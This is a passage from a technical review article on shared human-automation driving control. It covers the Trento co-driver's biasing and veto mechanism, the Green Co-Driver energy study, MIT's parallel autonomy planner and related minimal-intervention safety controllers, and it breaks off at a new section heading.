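Taken literally, however, the formula fails when the driver is touching neither pedal. In that case g − b is zero, so every action has a salience of zero and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The formula is probably not a misprint, because Plebe and colleagues give the same one.

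Another problem is that the term (g − b)·k is the same for every pair, so a light touch on the accelerator ranks the actions in the same order as a full press. This conflicts with Da Lio and colleagues' description, in which the effect of the pedal builds up until it is strong enough to change the agent's choice.

The formula also has a safety problem. While the driver is pressing the accelerator, every pair with a negative jerk gets a negative salience, which is lower than the zero given to a totally inhibited pair. If easing off were the only safe course, the formula would rank a collision above it. The simulated car did not behave this way, so the software presumably calculates something slightly different.

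A weight of 1 + (g − b)·k·j₀ would solve all three problems, as long as k is small enough to keep the weight positive. If k is 0.25 and the jerk ranges from −2 to +2 metres per second cubed, every pair has a weight of 1 when no pedal is pressed. With the accelerator halfway down, the weights run from 0.75 for the strongest slowing to 1.25 for the strongest speeding up. With it fully down, they run from 0.5 to 1.5. This formula is only a guess at what the Trento researchers intended, but it matches their description.

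The steering wheel acts on the lanes. For a road with a lane on either side, the combined salience is:

s(r₀, j₀) = max ( w_i · s_i(r₀, j₀) ), i ∈ {L, C, R, a}  (5)

L, C and R are the left, current and right lanes, and a is the whole drivable road. The driver's steering replaces two of the four weights:

w′_R = w_R · max(0.1, 1 + α)
w′_L = w_L · max(0.1, 1 − α)  (6)

Here w_R and w_L are the weights the agent uses when driving alone, w′_R and w′_L are the new weights, and α is how far the driver has turned the wheel, as a fraction of the turn that has the greatest effect. In these formulas α is positive to the right and negative to the left. In the description of the trials, however, α increases as the driver steers left, so there it presumably refers to the size of the turn.

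Turning the wheel halfway left (α = −0.5) multiplies the left lane's weight by 1.5 and the right lane's by 0.5. Turning it fully left doubles the left lane's weight and cuts the right lane's to a tenth. A lane's weight never falls below a tenth of its original value, so if the left and current lanes are both blocked, the agent can still move right even while the driver is steering left.

The driver can use the steering wheel to indicate a preference between lanes, but not to specify a path. Steering does not change the weights of the current lane or the drivable road as a whole, so a driver who steers towards the verge gets no response if there is no lane on that side, even if the agent's map shows the verge as drivable.

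### A worked example

Suppose the car is following a slightly slow vehicle, and all the weights are 1. The best action in the current lane has a salience of 0.60, and the best action in the left lane has 0.50 because changing lanes takes some effort for little gain. Without driver input, the agent stays in its lane.

The driver now starts turning the wheel to the left. If β is the size of the turn, from 0 to 1, the left lane's value becomes 0.50 × (1 + β). This exceeds 0.60 when β is above 0.2, so the agent changes lanes if the driver turns the wheel more than a fifth of the way.

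The table shows how the result depends on the traffic in the left lane. The current lane stays at 0.60 throughout.

| Left lane | No steering | Halfway left | Fully left | Can the driver obtain the lane change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Yes, above 0.2 |
| Partly inhibited | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 | Yes, above about 0.71 |
| More strongly inhibited | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | No |
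| Blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Steering cannot make the co-driver choose the left lane when that lane is blocked. If a car approaching from behind only partly inhibits the lane, the co-driver will still change lanes when the driver turns the wheel far enough, despite the smaller margin. Full steering doubles the left lane's weight, so the co-driver can choose it whenever its salience is more than half that of the current lane.

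The result in the third row depends on how good the alternative is, so it is not simply a refusal on safety grounds. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows down and the current lane's salience drops from 0.60 to 0.40. The more strongly inhibited lane change still has a salience of 0.50 at full steering, so it wins, although the left lane is no safer than before.

The pedals can also add to the effect of the wheel. If a lane change begins with a jerk of +1, fully pressing the accelerator multiplies its salience by 1.25 under the repaired pedal formula with k at 0.25. Steering fully left at the same time would raise the third row's value to 0.25 × 2 × 1.25, or about 0.63, which beats the current lane's 0.60 if the best way of staying in that lane begins with no jerk.

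Drivers cannot see any of these numbers. They would have to learn from experience how far to turn the wheel, and whether the car has ignored them because the lane is blocked or because they didn't turn it far enough. *The Green Co-Driver* (Da Lio, Shakthibala and colleagues, 2026) did not test whether drivers can learn this. It tested the same agent with 72 people in two driving simulators to find out whether they would accept energy-saving speeds. The researchers switched off the influence of the steering wheel and pedals to keep the results easy to interpret.

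### When the co-driver is certain to refuse

The agent applies inhibition before the weights, so no higher-level preference can restore an action that the lower level has set to zero. Da Lio and colleagues call this the principle of lower-level veto. In 2020 they argued that it removes the need to test whether the source of the preferences is safe, and they later described biasing as intrinsically safe. Plebe and colleagues go further, writing that the agent dismisses any action with low or inhibited salience.

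The formulas show only that the agent will not choose a totally inhibited action as long as the weights are positive and at least one safe action is left. The agent can still choose a partly inhibited action if the driver pushes for it. In one simulated trial, a request for more speed led the agent to cross an intersection with a smaller safety margin. The source of the preferences still needs testing because it affects how close the car will come to other road users.

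Treating every close pass as a collision would make refusals firmer, but it would also take away the agent's last resort in cases like the falling cone. A better solution might be to let the driver's input add weight only to actions that are not inhibited at all. The agent could still drive between two lanes in an emergency, but the driver could not make it do so at other times. However, a driver with a good reason to accept a smaller margin could no longer ask for one.

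Total inhibition also depends on accurate prediction. In the 1,680 cone simulations, the car's sensors could measure the cone's distance and speed but not its deceleration, so the agent predicted that the cone would travel further than it did. This error led it to inhibit the wrong actions and choose one that it did not predict would cause a collision. In lighter traffic, when the cone slowed by more than 4.5 metres per second squared, the car almost always hit it. Da Lio and colleagues attribute the collisions to the sensors' inability to measure deceleration.

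They acknowledge that the design assumes the agent's options are safe, which may hold for Level 3 and Level 4 systems under the conditions those systems are built for. For a Level 2 system that is confident about staying in its lane but unsure about changing lanes, they suggest that the car change lanes only if the system selects that option and the driver also steers that way.

The agent can also be too cautious. If something blocks the road, it might wait forever because it lacks the information that the gravel beside the asphalt is firm enough to drive on. For such cases, Da Lio and colleagues propose a mode that would give the driver tighter control once the driver's input passed a certain threshold. Plebe and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on persistence instead, so that the agent would follow the driver's input if the driver kept repeating it. Neither group had implemented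 its proposal.

In the tighter mode, every pair would start with the same value and the agent would copy the driver's actions. Obstacles would still cause partial inhibition, so the agent would resist an action that was certain to cause a collision. But refusal would no longer be guaranteed, because that requires total inhibition. A driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake and kept pressing could also pass either threshold.

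## What the Trento co-driver did with safe and unsafe requests

Da Lio and colleagues tested the driver's influence in five short drives on a straight, two-lane road in OpenDS, an open-source driving simulator. The driver used a keyboard's arrow keys instead of a steering wheel and pedals, and each tap turned the virtual wheel or pressed the virtual pedal a little further. The co-driver carried out the first three requests but not the last two.

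### Three requests the co-driver granted

In the first drive, the co-driver was following a car at 45 km/h where the speed limit was 50. Overtaking was safe but would have saved only eight seconds per kilometre, too little to justify changing lanes, so the co-driver stayed behind.

The driver started steering left about 310 metres into the drive. At about 350 metres the bias was strong enough to change the co-driver's choice, and it completed the lane change at about 390 metres. The driver kept the wheel turned until about 420 metres, but this had no further effect because there was no other lane to the left. At about 590 metres, after passing the slower car, the co-driver returned to the right lane by itself, because its own weights slightly favour that lane.

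At 45 km/h, the car took about three seconds to cover the 40 metres between the first tap and the decision. Most of that delay probably came from the keyboard, since the agent reconsiders its choice every 50 milliseconds. A driver with a real steering wheel could turn it as far in a fraction of a second. The driver could have cancelled the manoeuvre at any point by braking or steering right.

In the second drive, the traffic was the same, but the driver began pressing the accelerator at about 390 metres. About 30 metres later, the co-driver decided to overtake. The lane change took less time than in the first drive because the driver was explicitly asking for acceleration. Afterwards the co-driver again returned to the right lane, although the driver could have opposed this by continuing to favour the left.

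Here the driver asked to go faster, and the automated car changed lanes because the car ahead kept it from speeding up in the right lane. That suits a driver who wants to overtake, but it might surprise one who pressed the pedal without thinking about the other lane. On a three-lane road, the same request could make the car move over two lanes, unless the designers limited it to one at a time.

In the third drive, each lane had a car ahead travelling at 45 km/h. Changing lanes would gain nothing, so the co-driver stayed on the right until the driver steered left at about 400 metres. It then moved over and followed the car in the left lane at the same speed. The driver might have had a reason that was not in the software's data, such as a left turn further on. The co-driver could follow the request without that information, because the move was safe and the driver's preference outweighed its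 small disadvantage.

### A request with no effect and a request refused

The fourth drive had the same two cars ahead, but this time the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver held the virtual pedal fully down from about 400 to 580 metres, or about 14 seconds at 45 km/h, and the co-driver kept following the car in front.

In the fifth drive, the co-driver was following one car while another was overtaking it on the left. The driver turned the wheel all the way to the left, but the car alongside had already reduced the value of every action in that lane to zero, so the co-driver stayed on the right.

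Da Lio and colleagues describe the fourth request as rejected too, but the cause was different. Both lanes offered the same speed, so pressing the accelerator favoured them equally and did not change which ranked higher. If the car on the left had been slightly faster, the same press would have caused a lane change. In the fifth drive, the driver's input clearly favoured one option, but the co-driver ruled that option out because it would have caused a collision.

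The fourth drive involves safety in one respect, because the car ahead also inhibited speeding up behind it. If the driver had wanted to tailgate, the co-driver would have refused a dangerous request. It cannot distinguish a driver who wants a faster lane from one who wants to close the gap.

The driver cannot easily tell the two outcomes apart either, because the car carries on in both cases. A short message could tell the driver that neither lane is faster, so they can stop pressing the pedal, or that a car is alongside, so they can check the mirror and wait.

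The veto in the fifth drive applies only while the lane is blocked. If the overtaking car slows down and leaves a gap, the agent updates its values and the lane change becomes available. If the driver is still steering left, the co-driver changes lanes without waiting for a new request.

A preference that comes from a rule can stay active in the same way. Da Lio and colleagues simulated the agent returning to the right lane after passing a stopped obstacle, and they note that the preference for that lane can be left on permanently. The team had also tried this overtaking manoeuvre with a real car, a Jeep Renegade.

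A request that stays active is convenient for a driver waiting for a gap. But a driver who has held the wheel to the left for ten seconds with no response may no longer expect one. To avoid surprising the driver, the car could signal that it is about to move or let an unanswered request expire.

### The intersection and the winding road

The researchers also published three videos of more complicated situations. One shows an intersection with two-way traffic and compares what the co-driver does on its own with what it does when the driver asks for more speed. When the driver asks, the co-driver accepts a partly inhibited action and crosses with a smaller safety margin.

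This is the clearest evidence that the driver can affect how much risk the co-driver takes. How much that matters depends on what partial inhibition represents. Da Lio and colleagues applied it in 2020 to actions with a lower probability of collision, and in a later paper to "close encounters" with obstacles. If it reflects a real chance of a collision, the driver at the intersection was accepting extra risk for everyone crossing it.

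Plebe and colleagues propose that the agent be responsible for carrying out manoeuvres safely, while the person chooses the driving style, such as faster or slower, cautious or aggressive. In the intersection video, however, the driver asked only for a faster style and got a less safe manoeuvre. For the division to work, designers would have to set a minimum safety margin that no style setting could reduce.

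It is harder to explain why the accelerator changed the co-driver's behaviour at the intersection but not behind the car in the fourth drive. Following more closely would presumably also have been a partly inhibited action. The value of speeding up may fall so steeply behind another car that even fully pressing the accelerator cannot compensate. If so, whether the driver can reduce a safety margin depends on how the designers tuned the values for each situation, which would need testing case by case.

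In another video, the driver asks the co-driver to go as fast as possible in the left lane of a winding two-way road, the lane for oncoming traffic. The co-driver complies when it can and returns to the right lane when it meets other vehicles. At one point it abandons an overtaking manoeuvre that it had started under the driver's strong influence. This is a harder test than the fifth drive because the co-driver has to get out of a dangerous position after accepting the request.

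It also depends on detecting oncoming vehicles early enough, because an undetected vehicle cannot inhibit any action. In the Jeep simulation, the agent first detected the stopped obstacle from 100 metres away. If it detected an oncoming car at the same distance, with both vehicles travelling at 50 km/h, they would meet in 3.6 seconds. The lane change in the first drive took about three seconds. Braking would add some time, but a bend that hid the other car until it was 60 metres away would leave only 2.2 seconds.

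A solid centre line would largely prevent this, because the agent does not treat a lane across a solid line as a legal option. On a blind bend, the safety of the driver's request might therefore depend on whether the road authority had painted a solid line.

In the remaining video, a driver brakes and steers right to make the co-driver stop in a free parking space. Neither input specifies a parking space, but together they favour it over the other options.

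### What the simulations did not test

The fifth drive confirms that the software applies the veto as designed. It adds little evidence about how safe the design would be on a real road, since the result follows from multiplying by zero. A single drive beside one clearly visible car cannot show whether the agent would assign a value of zero whenever it should, which is the harder problem.

Da Lio and colleagues present their work as a study of how to influence the agent and explicitly exclude how people feel and react, so they considered a keyboard good enough. The trials therefore cannot show whether a driver would understand a refusal, accept it or keep resisting it.

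Da Lio and colleagues quote the design researcher Donald Norman's description of a rider and a horse who can each "read" the other. In their system, the driver's movements influence the agent, but the inert wheel and pedals give the driver no feedback. Flemisch and colleagues had wanted the user to feel what the vehicle was about to do and how serious the situation was. A driver whose wheel turns freely while the car goes straight might reasonably conclude that the steering has failed.

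The agent assessed the traffic correctly in all five drives. The Delft experiment on shared and traded control had the opposite limitation, because in every failure the automation was wrong and the driver was right. Neither study shows what happens when the car has to refuse some requests and accept others without knowing in advance whether the driver or the automation has made a mistake.

In an ordinary car, pressing the brake pedal applies the brakes, but with the Trento co-driver it only adds weight to slower actions. If the driver braked for a child whom the sensors had missed, the agent would probably slow down, since other actions would be unlikely to have as much weight. However, the five drives did not include an emergency stop.

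Plebe and colleagues describe only the same five tests, but they give an example of how the co-driver could change driving habits. A driver stuck behind another vehicle may edge towards the middle of the road to see whether overtaking is possible. The driver would not need to do this with the co-driver, which assesses the manoeuvre itself and would ignore the steering input if overtaking were too risky.

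However, if overtaking were safe, the same input could start the manoeuvre even if the driver only wanted to look. Plebe and colleagues acknowledge that people would need time to get used to this way of driving.

### Letting the driver insist or confirm

The proposed tighter mode, in which the agent copies the driver's actions, is meant for situations such as Plebe and colleagues' example of a fallen tree blocking a road with firm gravel beside it.

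Da Lio and colleagues also justify the mode by the ethical principle that artificial intelligence should never hinder the human will. Taken literally, this would also rule out the veto in the fifth drive, since the driver wanted to change lanes. The practical argument is more convincing because it applies only when the driver knows something the agent does not.

A threshold based on the size of the input cannot identify those cases. In the fifth drive, the driver turned the wheel as far as the system could register, so any threshold that a driver could reach beside a fallen tree is one that a driver could also reach beside an occupied lane. The car would then no longer be certain to refuse.

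Plebe and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on persistence, but this has a similar problem. The driver in the fourth drive kept the accelerator fully pressed for about 14 seconds, so a ten-second threshold would have given them direct control while their car was following another at 45 km/h. A longer threshold would reduce the risk but make the mode more frustrating to use at a real blockage.

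The situation could be a better basis than the driver's determination for deciding when to offer direct control. For example, the car might offer it only after stopping and finding no way forward, and then keep its speed below walking pace. At 5 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops within 20 centimetres, so a mistake would usually do little harm. These conditions would cover the gravel and the fallen tree without weakening the veto in moving traffic. They would not help a driver who needed to swerve at speed to avoid something the sensors had missed.

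Under the second proposal, an agent that is unsure whether to change lanes would do so only if the driver's input also favoured it. Da Lio and colleagues treat that input as implicit confirmation.

This makes the driver's agreement necessary but not sufficient, so it is more cautious than the system in the five drives. Its weakness is that the input shows only what the driver wants. In the third drive, the driver's steering would have counted as confirmation whether or not the driver had checked the left lane. The accelerator would be even less reliable, because the driver in the second drive triggered a lane change without touching the steering. A designer could require both a steering input and evidence from an eye-tracking camera that the driver had looked in the mirror.

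Da Lio and colleagues did not test this proposal either.

### The Green Co-Driver

In April 2026, Da Lio and colleagues published the study of 72 people that used the same driving agent to test energy-saving speeds. A separate program calculated a speed for each part of the route, and the agent followed it unless safety or traffic required something else. The program chose the speeds that minimised a total cost, J:

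J = ∫₀ᵀ [(1 − w)·L_d + w·L_t / L₀] dt

L_d represents the preferences of a typical driver, L_t is the power the car loses, L₀ puts the two on a comparable scale and T is the duration of the trip. The setting w controls the balance between driver preferences and energy use, and is separate from the weights the agent gives to lanes. At w = 0 the car drives much as a typical person would. At w = 1 only energy matters, and without other constraints the program would set the speed to about 30 km/h, which would be dangerous on a motorway.

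Thirty people took part at the Politecnico di Milano and 42 at the University of Trento, and the two universities used different driving simulators. The route was about 11 kilometres long and included motorway, rural roads and a town. Participants first rode as passengers at three settings, in random order, then drove the route themselves. The table gives the travel times and ranges that the researchers showed participants in Trento.

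| Energy-saving setting | Travel time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 min 31 s | 243 km |
| 10% | 10 min 48 s | 382 km |
| 50% | 12 min 23 s | 490 km |

Moving from 0% to 10% increased travel time by about 13.5% and cut energy use by about 34%. The energy figure comes from calculated speed profiles. In the simulators, the car took bends more slowly than in those profiles to reduce motion sickness, and its range rose by 57% instead of the calculated 52%. Much of the saving came from slowing down early and coasting instead of braking. Going from 10% to 50% brought a smaller benefit for a similar loss of speed.

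Most participants preferred the 10% setting, and a smaller group preferred 0%. Participants found manual driving the most exciting, and their ratings fell as the car drove more economically. The preference for 10% despite this suggests that many would give up a little time and enjoyment for a much longer range.

Some of this enthusiasm may reflect who took part. The University of Trento's *Green Co-Driver* reports that the Trento participants were volunteers from the department that helped develop the system. They were more willing to use it than the Milan participants (p ≈ 0.03), although the two sites also used different simulators.

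Participants complained most often about roundabouts. When driving manually, they tended to cut across the lanes to take a straighter, faster path, while the co-driver stayed in its lane. The biasing method relies on the driver and the agent recognising similar options, but even on an ordinary roundabout with no traffic, people routinely chose a path that the agent did not.

The energy setting is a preference the car can safely accommodate, at least over the range tested. It changed how quickly the car accelerated and how fast it cruised, but not the program's limit on speed in bends. At the simulated intersection, by contrast, the driver's preference for speed reduced a safety margin.

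The original plan was closer to the five drives. *Green Co-Driver*, the project description from Milan's DriSMi simulator laboratory, describes drivers using the pedals and steering wheel to shift the balance towards speed, and tests of this interaction in both simulators. The interaction was switched off for the published study, whose results concern only whether people accept an adjustable preference. Participants could not request more speed or a lane change during their rides, so the study did not test how they would respond to a refusal.

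## Correcting the driver as little as possible: MIT's parallel autonomy

The Trento co-driver uses the driver's input to choose between manoeuvres it has planned itself. Parallel autonomy, an approach from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead passes the driver's steering and acceleration on to the car and changes them only if they would cause a collision or take the car off the road. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues describe a planner that does this in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* and extend it in *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* (2017).

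Under the principle of minimal intervention, the automated system should override unsafe driver inputs, but change them only as much as the safety constraints require. Drivers can still do things the software would never choose, such as waiting at a junction for no reason, but they cannot break a constraint by pressing the pedals or steering harder.

### What the planner calculates

The planner uses receding-horizon planning, also known as model predictive control. It plans nine seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, then takes new measurements and plans again, at least ten times a second. Each plan has ten steps of 0.1 seconds and 40 steps of 0.2 seconds.

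For every step k, it chooses an acceleration and a speed at which to turn the front wheels. It looks for the values that minimise this total:

Σ [ β·ω(t_k)·J_h + (1 − ω(t_k))·J_t ]·Δt_k

J_h is the cost of departing from the driver's command, J_t is the cost of a poor path, and Δt_k is the length of the step. With the weights that Schwarting and colleagues used, the first cost is:

J_h = (a_k − a_h)² + 2·(δ_k − δ_h)²

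Here a_h and δ_h are the acceleration and front-wheel angle the driver is asking for now, and a_k and δ_k are the planned ones. If the plan matches the driver's command, J_h is zero.

The weights also determine what counts as a small correction. Turning the front wheels by an extra 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) adds a penalty of 0.02, the same as changing the acceleration by 0.14 metres per second squared. At 36 km/h, that steering change is a fairly sharp turn, while the acceleration change is barely noticeable. The weights therefore favour steering when either steering or braking would avoid a hazard.

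The path cost J_t rewards progress along the road. It penalises distance from the middle of the lane, strong control inputs and fast turning.

The factor ω(t) starts at 1 and shrinks tenfold every half second, shifting the emphasis from the driver's command to the path. With β set at 500, the driver's command has a weight of 5 one second into the plan, against about 1 for the path, and a weight of 0.05 after two seconds. The planner does not predict what the driver will do later, so it gives the current command little influence over the later steps. Those steps mainly establish that the car can continue safely.

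The plan must also satisfy several constraints:

- The car's position, heading and speed must change in the way a model of the car predicts.
- The whole car must stay between the edges of the road and clear of fixed obstacles.
- Speed, steering, acceleration and cornering must stay within set limits, which can include the legal speed limit.
- The car must stay out of the area that any other road user might occupy.

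The planner can increase one cost to reduce another, but it must satisfy every constraint. The driver's command appears only in the costs, so the planner can depart from it to satisfy a constraint.

### Allowing for what other vehicles might do

The planner draws an ellipse around each of the other vehicles and covers its own car with four discs. Each disc must stay outside every ellipse at every step:

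(Δx/A)² + (Δy/B)² > 1

Δx and Δy are the distances from the centre of the disc to the centre of the other vehicle, measured along and across that vehicle's direction of travel. A and B set the length and width of the ellipse, and each combines the size of the other vehicle, the radius of the disc and an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance grows with time, but Schwarting and colleagues cap it, especially sideways, because vehicles usually stay in their lanes.

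Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres from the point where the driver wants to cross its lane, travelling at 12 metres per second. The driver needs 4.5 seconds to get clear, and by then the oncoming car should be 6 metres short of that point. The planner still rules out the turn if the ellipse extends 12 metres ahead of the oncoming car by that time, because the ellipse then covers the crossing point.

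A threshold, p_ε, controls the size of the allowance and therefore how cautious the car is. Schwarting and colleagues call it the accepted probability of collision, but their formula compares it with a probability density, which is a probability per square metre. The actual risk therefore also depends on how much road the two vehicles cover.

### A left turn across traffic

In one simulated drive, an aggressive driver tried to accelerate into a junction while other vehicles were passing. The computer interpreted the driver's use of the pedal as a request for acceleration and predicted where the other vehicles would be over the next nine seconds. It could allow this acceleration as long as the car could still stop short of them. As the car got closer, the highest safe acceleration fell and then became negative, so the car braked.

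The system stopped the car, let the other vehicles pass, and allowed the driver to join the traffic when the gap was large enough. It would also stop the car if the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, because its calculation does not depend on the reason for the input.

The driver then approached a slower vehicle and accelerated towards it. The system braked gradually at first, then as hard as it could, and allowed the driver to overtake once the oncoming traffic had passed. It also countered the driver's steering twice, when the car was about to cross the right edge of the road.

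Schwarting and colleagues measured intervention by averaging the changes to acceleration and steering, each as a percentage of the largest possible change. Intervention averaged 23% for this driver and peaked at 71%. Turning full acceleration into equally hard braking counts as only 50% by itself, so the system must also have changed the steering considerably at the peak.

A calmer driver in the same traffic had an average intervention of 3% and a maximum of 16%. This driver waited at the junction longer than safety required, and the system did not move the car, even though the system's path cost rewards progress.

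### What was simulated and what ran on a real car

People used a real steering wheel and pedals in these tests, but the car, road and traffic were simulated. The first paper reports 50 randomly generated versions of the junction scenario and the second reports 100. The researchers deliberately gave unsafe inputs that would have caused crashes without the system, but there were no collisions.

That is encouraging, but 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. All the scenarios were also variations on one situation, and the planner was given the current position of its own car and the road edges, which a real car would have to estimate with its sensors.

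The traffic tests used a simple model of the car that ignores skidding. Schwarting and colleagues tested a more detailed model of tyre grip on a snowy race track without traffic. When an obstacle such as a stationary deer suddenly appeared, the car swerved around it and kept accelerating, because the cost function does not reward slowing down near an obstacle. The researchers did not use the detailed model in traffic because the solver could not find a solution in some scenarios, so the results do not cover traffic on a slippery road.

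*A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, by Naser, Dorhout and colleagues at MIT, describes a real car, a 2015 Toyota Prius whose wiring the team modified so that a computer could read and replace the signals from the steering wheel and pedals. They drove it on closed tracks with a much simpler controller. If the driver exceeded a calculated safe speed or steered too far from the suggested angle, the computer took over until the car was back within the limits.

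The test showed that the hardware could intervene and return control, but it did not test the nine-second planner. The speed controller switched back and forth often enough that Naser and colleagues planned to add a filter to reduce the number of takeovers. After a takeover, the car took about half a second to slow to the safe speed.

### Trying thousands of inputs at once

Schwarting and colleagues' planner assumes the driver wants to make progress along a road. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) removed that assumption in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*. Their method requires no information about where the user is going, or whether the user has a destination.

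At each moment, the computer takes about 10,000 evenly spaced inputs and predicts what would happen if the user held each one constant for a short time. It discards those that lead to an unsafe state and applies the remaining input closest to the user's. The predictions come from a model learned from data, in a form that lets a graphics processor calculate thousands of paths in parallel. The computer repeated this process about 100 times a second for a simulated balance robot and 60 times a second for a simulated race car.

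Twenty people operated both the robot and the car. They could do whatever they liked, but had to try to keep the robot from falling and the car on the track. They made ten attempts with assistance and ten without on each machine. Each attempt lasted up to 20 seconds for the robot and 30 seconds for the car.

With assistance, people completed significantly more attempts safely and lasted significantly longer before failing (p < 0.005). This was true of both machines, but the improvement was larger for the robot, perhaps because people had more experience with cars. In a questionnaire, participants said the assistance helped them keep the robot safe and carry out their intended commands. They strongly preferred having it and did not find it frustrating.

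The race car results also show a limit of sampling. The car has three controls (steering, accelerator and brake), so 10,120 samples provide only about 20 values for each. Using a fixed set of inputs could therefore change a safe command by as much as about 0.05, on a scale where full steering is 1, while Broad and colleagues calculate a maximum of 0.0002. The average distance between the driver's command and the nearest safe sample was 0.05 without assistance and 0.07 with it, and much of that distance may come from rounding to the nearest sample.

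A more important weakness is that the method assumes the user will hold the same input. A driver who enters a bend fast and intends to brake in half a second is safe, but the computer may reject the input because it predicts that the driver will not brake. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes makes this mistake. They suggest that recalculating many times a second may limit the effect on users, but they did not test this.

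### When the driver's behaviour keeps changing

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) uses a model of a driver who switches randomly between two modes. The driver pays more attention to reaching a desired speed in the low-difficulty mode and reacts more to the speed of the car ahead in the high-difficulty mode. Wu and colleagues estimated the switching rates from recorded motorway traffic. On average, the driver stays in the low-difficulty mode for about 22 seconds and in the high-difficulty mode for about nine.

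The controller cannot observe the mode directly and sometimes estimates it wrongly. It adds its own acceleration to the driver's:

u = u_H + u_AV

Its purpose is to stop a disturbance from growing as it passes down a line of cars. If the car ahead of the one changing lanes brakes briefly, the car behind should vary its speed no more than the car ahead did. Wu and colleagues divide the speed variation of the car behind by that of the car ahead, and the ratio should be 1 or less. In 100 simulations, the ratio averaged 1.59 with the driver alone and 0.86 with a controller that was free to intervene as much as it needed.

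They then added a penalty on the controller's effort. Raising the penalty reduced the automation's share of total effort from about 75% to below 43%. At a moderate setting, the ratio stayed close to 0.86 and the ride was smoother, but the lane change took about 6 seconds instead of 4.6. The driver alone took 7.5 seconds in one representative run.

The guarantee weakens as the penalty increases. Without the penalty, the controller is guaranteed to keep the ratio below 1. At the highest penalty, the guaranteed limit is more than twice as high, so it no longer rules out a growing disturbance. In a simulation based on a recorded lane change, the penalised controller only reduced the ratio to 2.02, from 2.28 with the driver alone.

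Wu and colleagues' controller minimises intervention in a different way from MIT's. It is always active, even when the driver is doing nothing unsafe, but is designed to keep its control effort low. It controls only speed and does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision. Its contribution is to account for changes in a driver's behaviour without predicting exactly when they will happen. No human drivers took part, so the results also depend on whether two modes are enough to describe a human driver.

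### Small corrections now, harder ones later

A system that intervenes as little as possible at each moment may have to intervene more later. In the earlier example of the car approaching a stopped lorry, braking at 3.3 metres per second squared would be enough if it began at once. A system that let the driver continue for as long as possible would have to brake at 6.

Schwarting and colleagues use a path cost that penalises strong inputs later in the plan, which encourages a slight correction early. They argue that this also avoids startling the driver. The drawback is that the system sometimes nudges a driver whose input is still safe, so it does not strictly follow the principle of minimal intervention.

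The smallest correction now could leave the car with no safe action later. Recursive feasibility would guarantee against this, because it means that if the planner has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. Schwarting and colleagues do not guarantee recursive feasibility, and they leave the question of what the car should do when the solver finds no solution to future work.

Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, address the problem by calculating in advance a set of states from which a safe action always exists. In the lorry example, the set would contain every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. The controller then has to look only one step ahead:

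minimise |u − u_r|², subject to x_next ∈ S

Here u_r is the user's input, u is the input the controller applies, and S is the precomputed set. The next state, x_next, must be inside S for every disturbance within known limits, so that a safe action exists at that step and at every later one.

The "non-convex" in the title refers to the shape of the safe region. A region is convex if a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. The space around an obstacle is not convex, because a line from one side to the other can pass through the obstacle. Chaubey and colleagues describe this space by requiring the robot to be to the left of a rectangle, to its right, above it or below it. The controller can switch between these sides from one step to the next, so the user can go around the obstacle either way.

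The researchers tested this with 66 people who used a joystick to guide a simulated robot through a maze. With assistance there were no collisions, and people finished sooner than when they avoided collisions without it. The researchers also used the controller to guide a robot arm with a 19-millimetre peg through 32-millimetre passages.

The guarantee does not yet apply to a car in traffic. It assumes fixed obstacles and a linear model of the robot's motion. The controller also calculates its sets for one side of one obstacle at a time, and an action that avoids one obstacle may not avoid another. This is unlikely to matter in the maze, where the robot can brake independently in each direction, but a car has less freedom because it needs its tyres' grip for both steering and braking.

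### Depending on predictions

The planner can make good decisions only if it predicts other road users well. If the ellipses are too small, the car may accept a dangerous gap, and if they are too large, they may cover every gap in busy traffic. In one comparison, Schwarting and colleagues' planner let a driver merge in front of another vehicle when the planner ignored uncertainty, but not when it took uncertainty into account.

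They reply that the car will be less cautious in practice than its nine-second plan suggests, because it replans at least ten times a second and the other vehicle's position becomes more certain as the predicted moment gets closer. Replanning helps when the car can wait, but it helps less when the driver has to commit to a gap several seconds in advance. The planner also does not account for how others respond to the car, so it may reject a gap that another driver would have opened by slowing down.

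Naser and colleagues argue more broadly that if the system can't determine what to do, it can leave control to the driver, and the car should then be no less safe than with the driver alone. But this argument covers only cases in which the system detects its own uncertainty, not those in which its sensors have missed something. It also assumes that people drive just as carefully when they expect the system to protect them.

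### Corrections the driver does not notice

Broad and colleagues saw participants deliberately operate at the edge of safety to test the assistance, while the same people were much more cautious without it. In the maze study, some people reported taking shorter, more aggressive routes with assistance. Participants who used the assistance first were also slower when they later went without it, which suggests they may have come to rely on it.

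People may also fail to notice how much the system is doing. When the controller was on, participants in the maze study agreed more strongly that the robot accurately followed their actions, even though only the controller could change their input. They may have been judging whether the robot went where they wanted. If the car briefly holds back a driver who accelerates into too small a gap, the driver might likewise conclude that the gap was fine.

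Schwarting and colleagues hope that gradual corrections will make drivers more alert, but this conflicts with their aim of making the system seem inactive unless a constraint is about to apply. Unlike a haptic steering wheel, the wheel and pedals in the MIT simulations gave the driver no feedback, and the researchers left the effect of nudging on drivers to future research. They cite an earlier study in which drivers accepted a surprising amount of intervention as long as they achieved their own goals. That suggests people would tolerate the system, but a driver also needs to know when it has prevented a crash.

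## A safety filter tested on racing drivers

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested a system similar to MIT's on 83 people in a racing simulator and measured how they responded to its corrections. Their human-centred safety filter came from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute. Like any safety filter, it checks the driver's inputs before they take effect and changes any that are unsafe. It relies on a score that a neural network learned by practising in the simulator, rather than predicting the car's path from equations.

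### Taking over at the last moment

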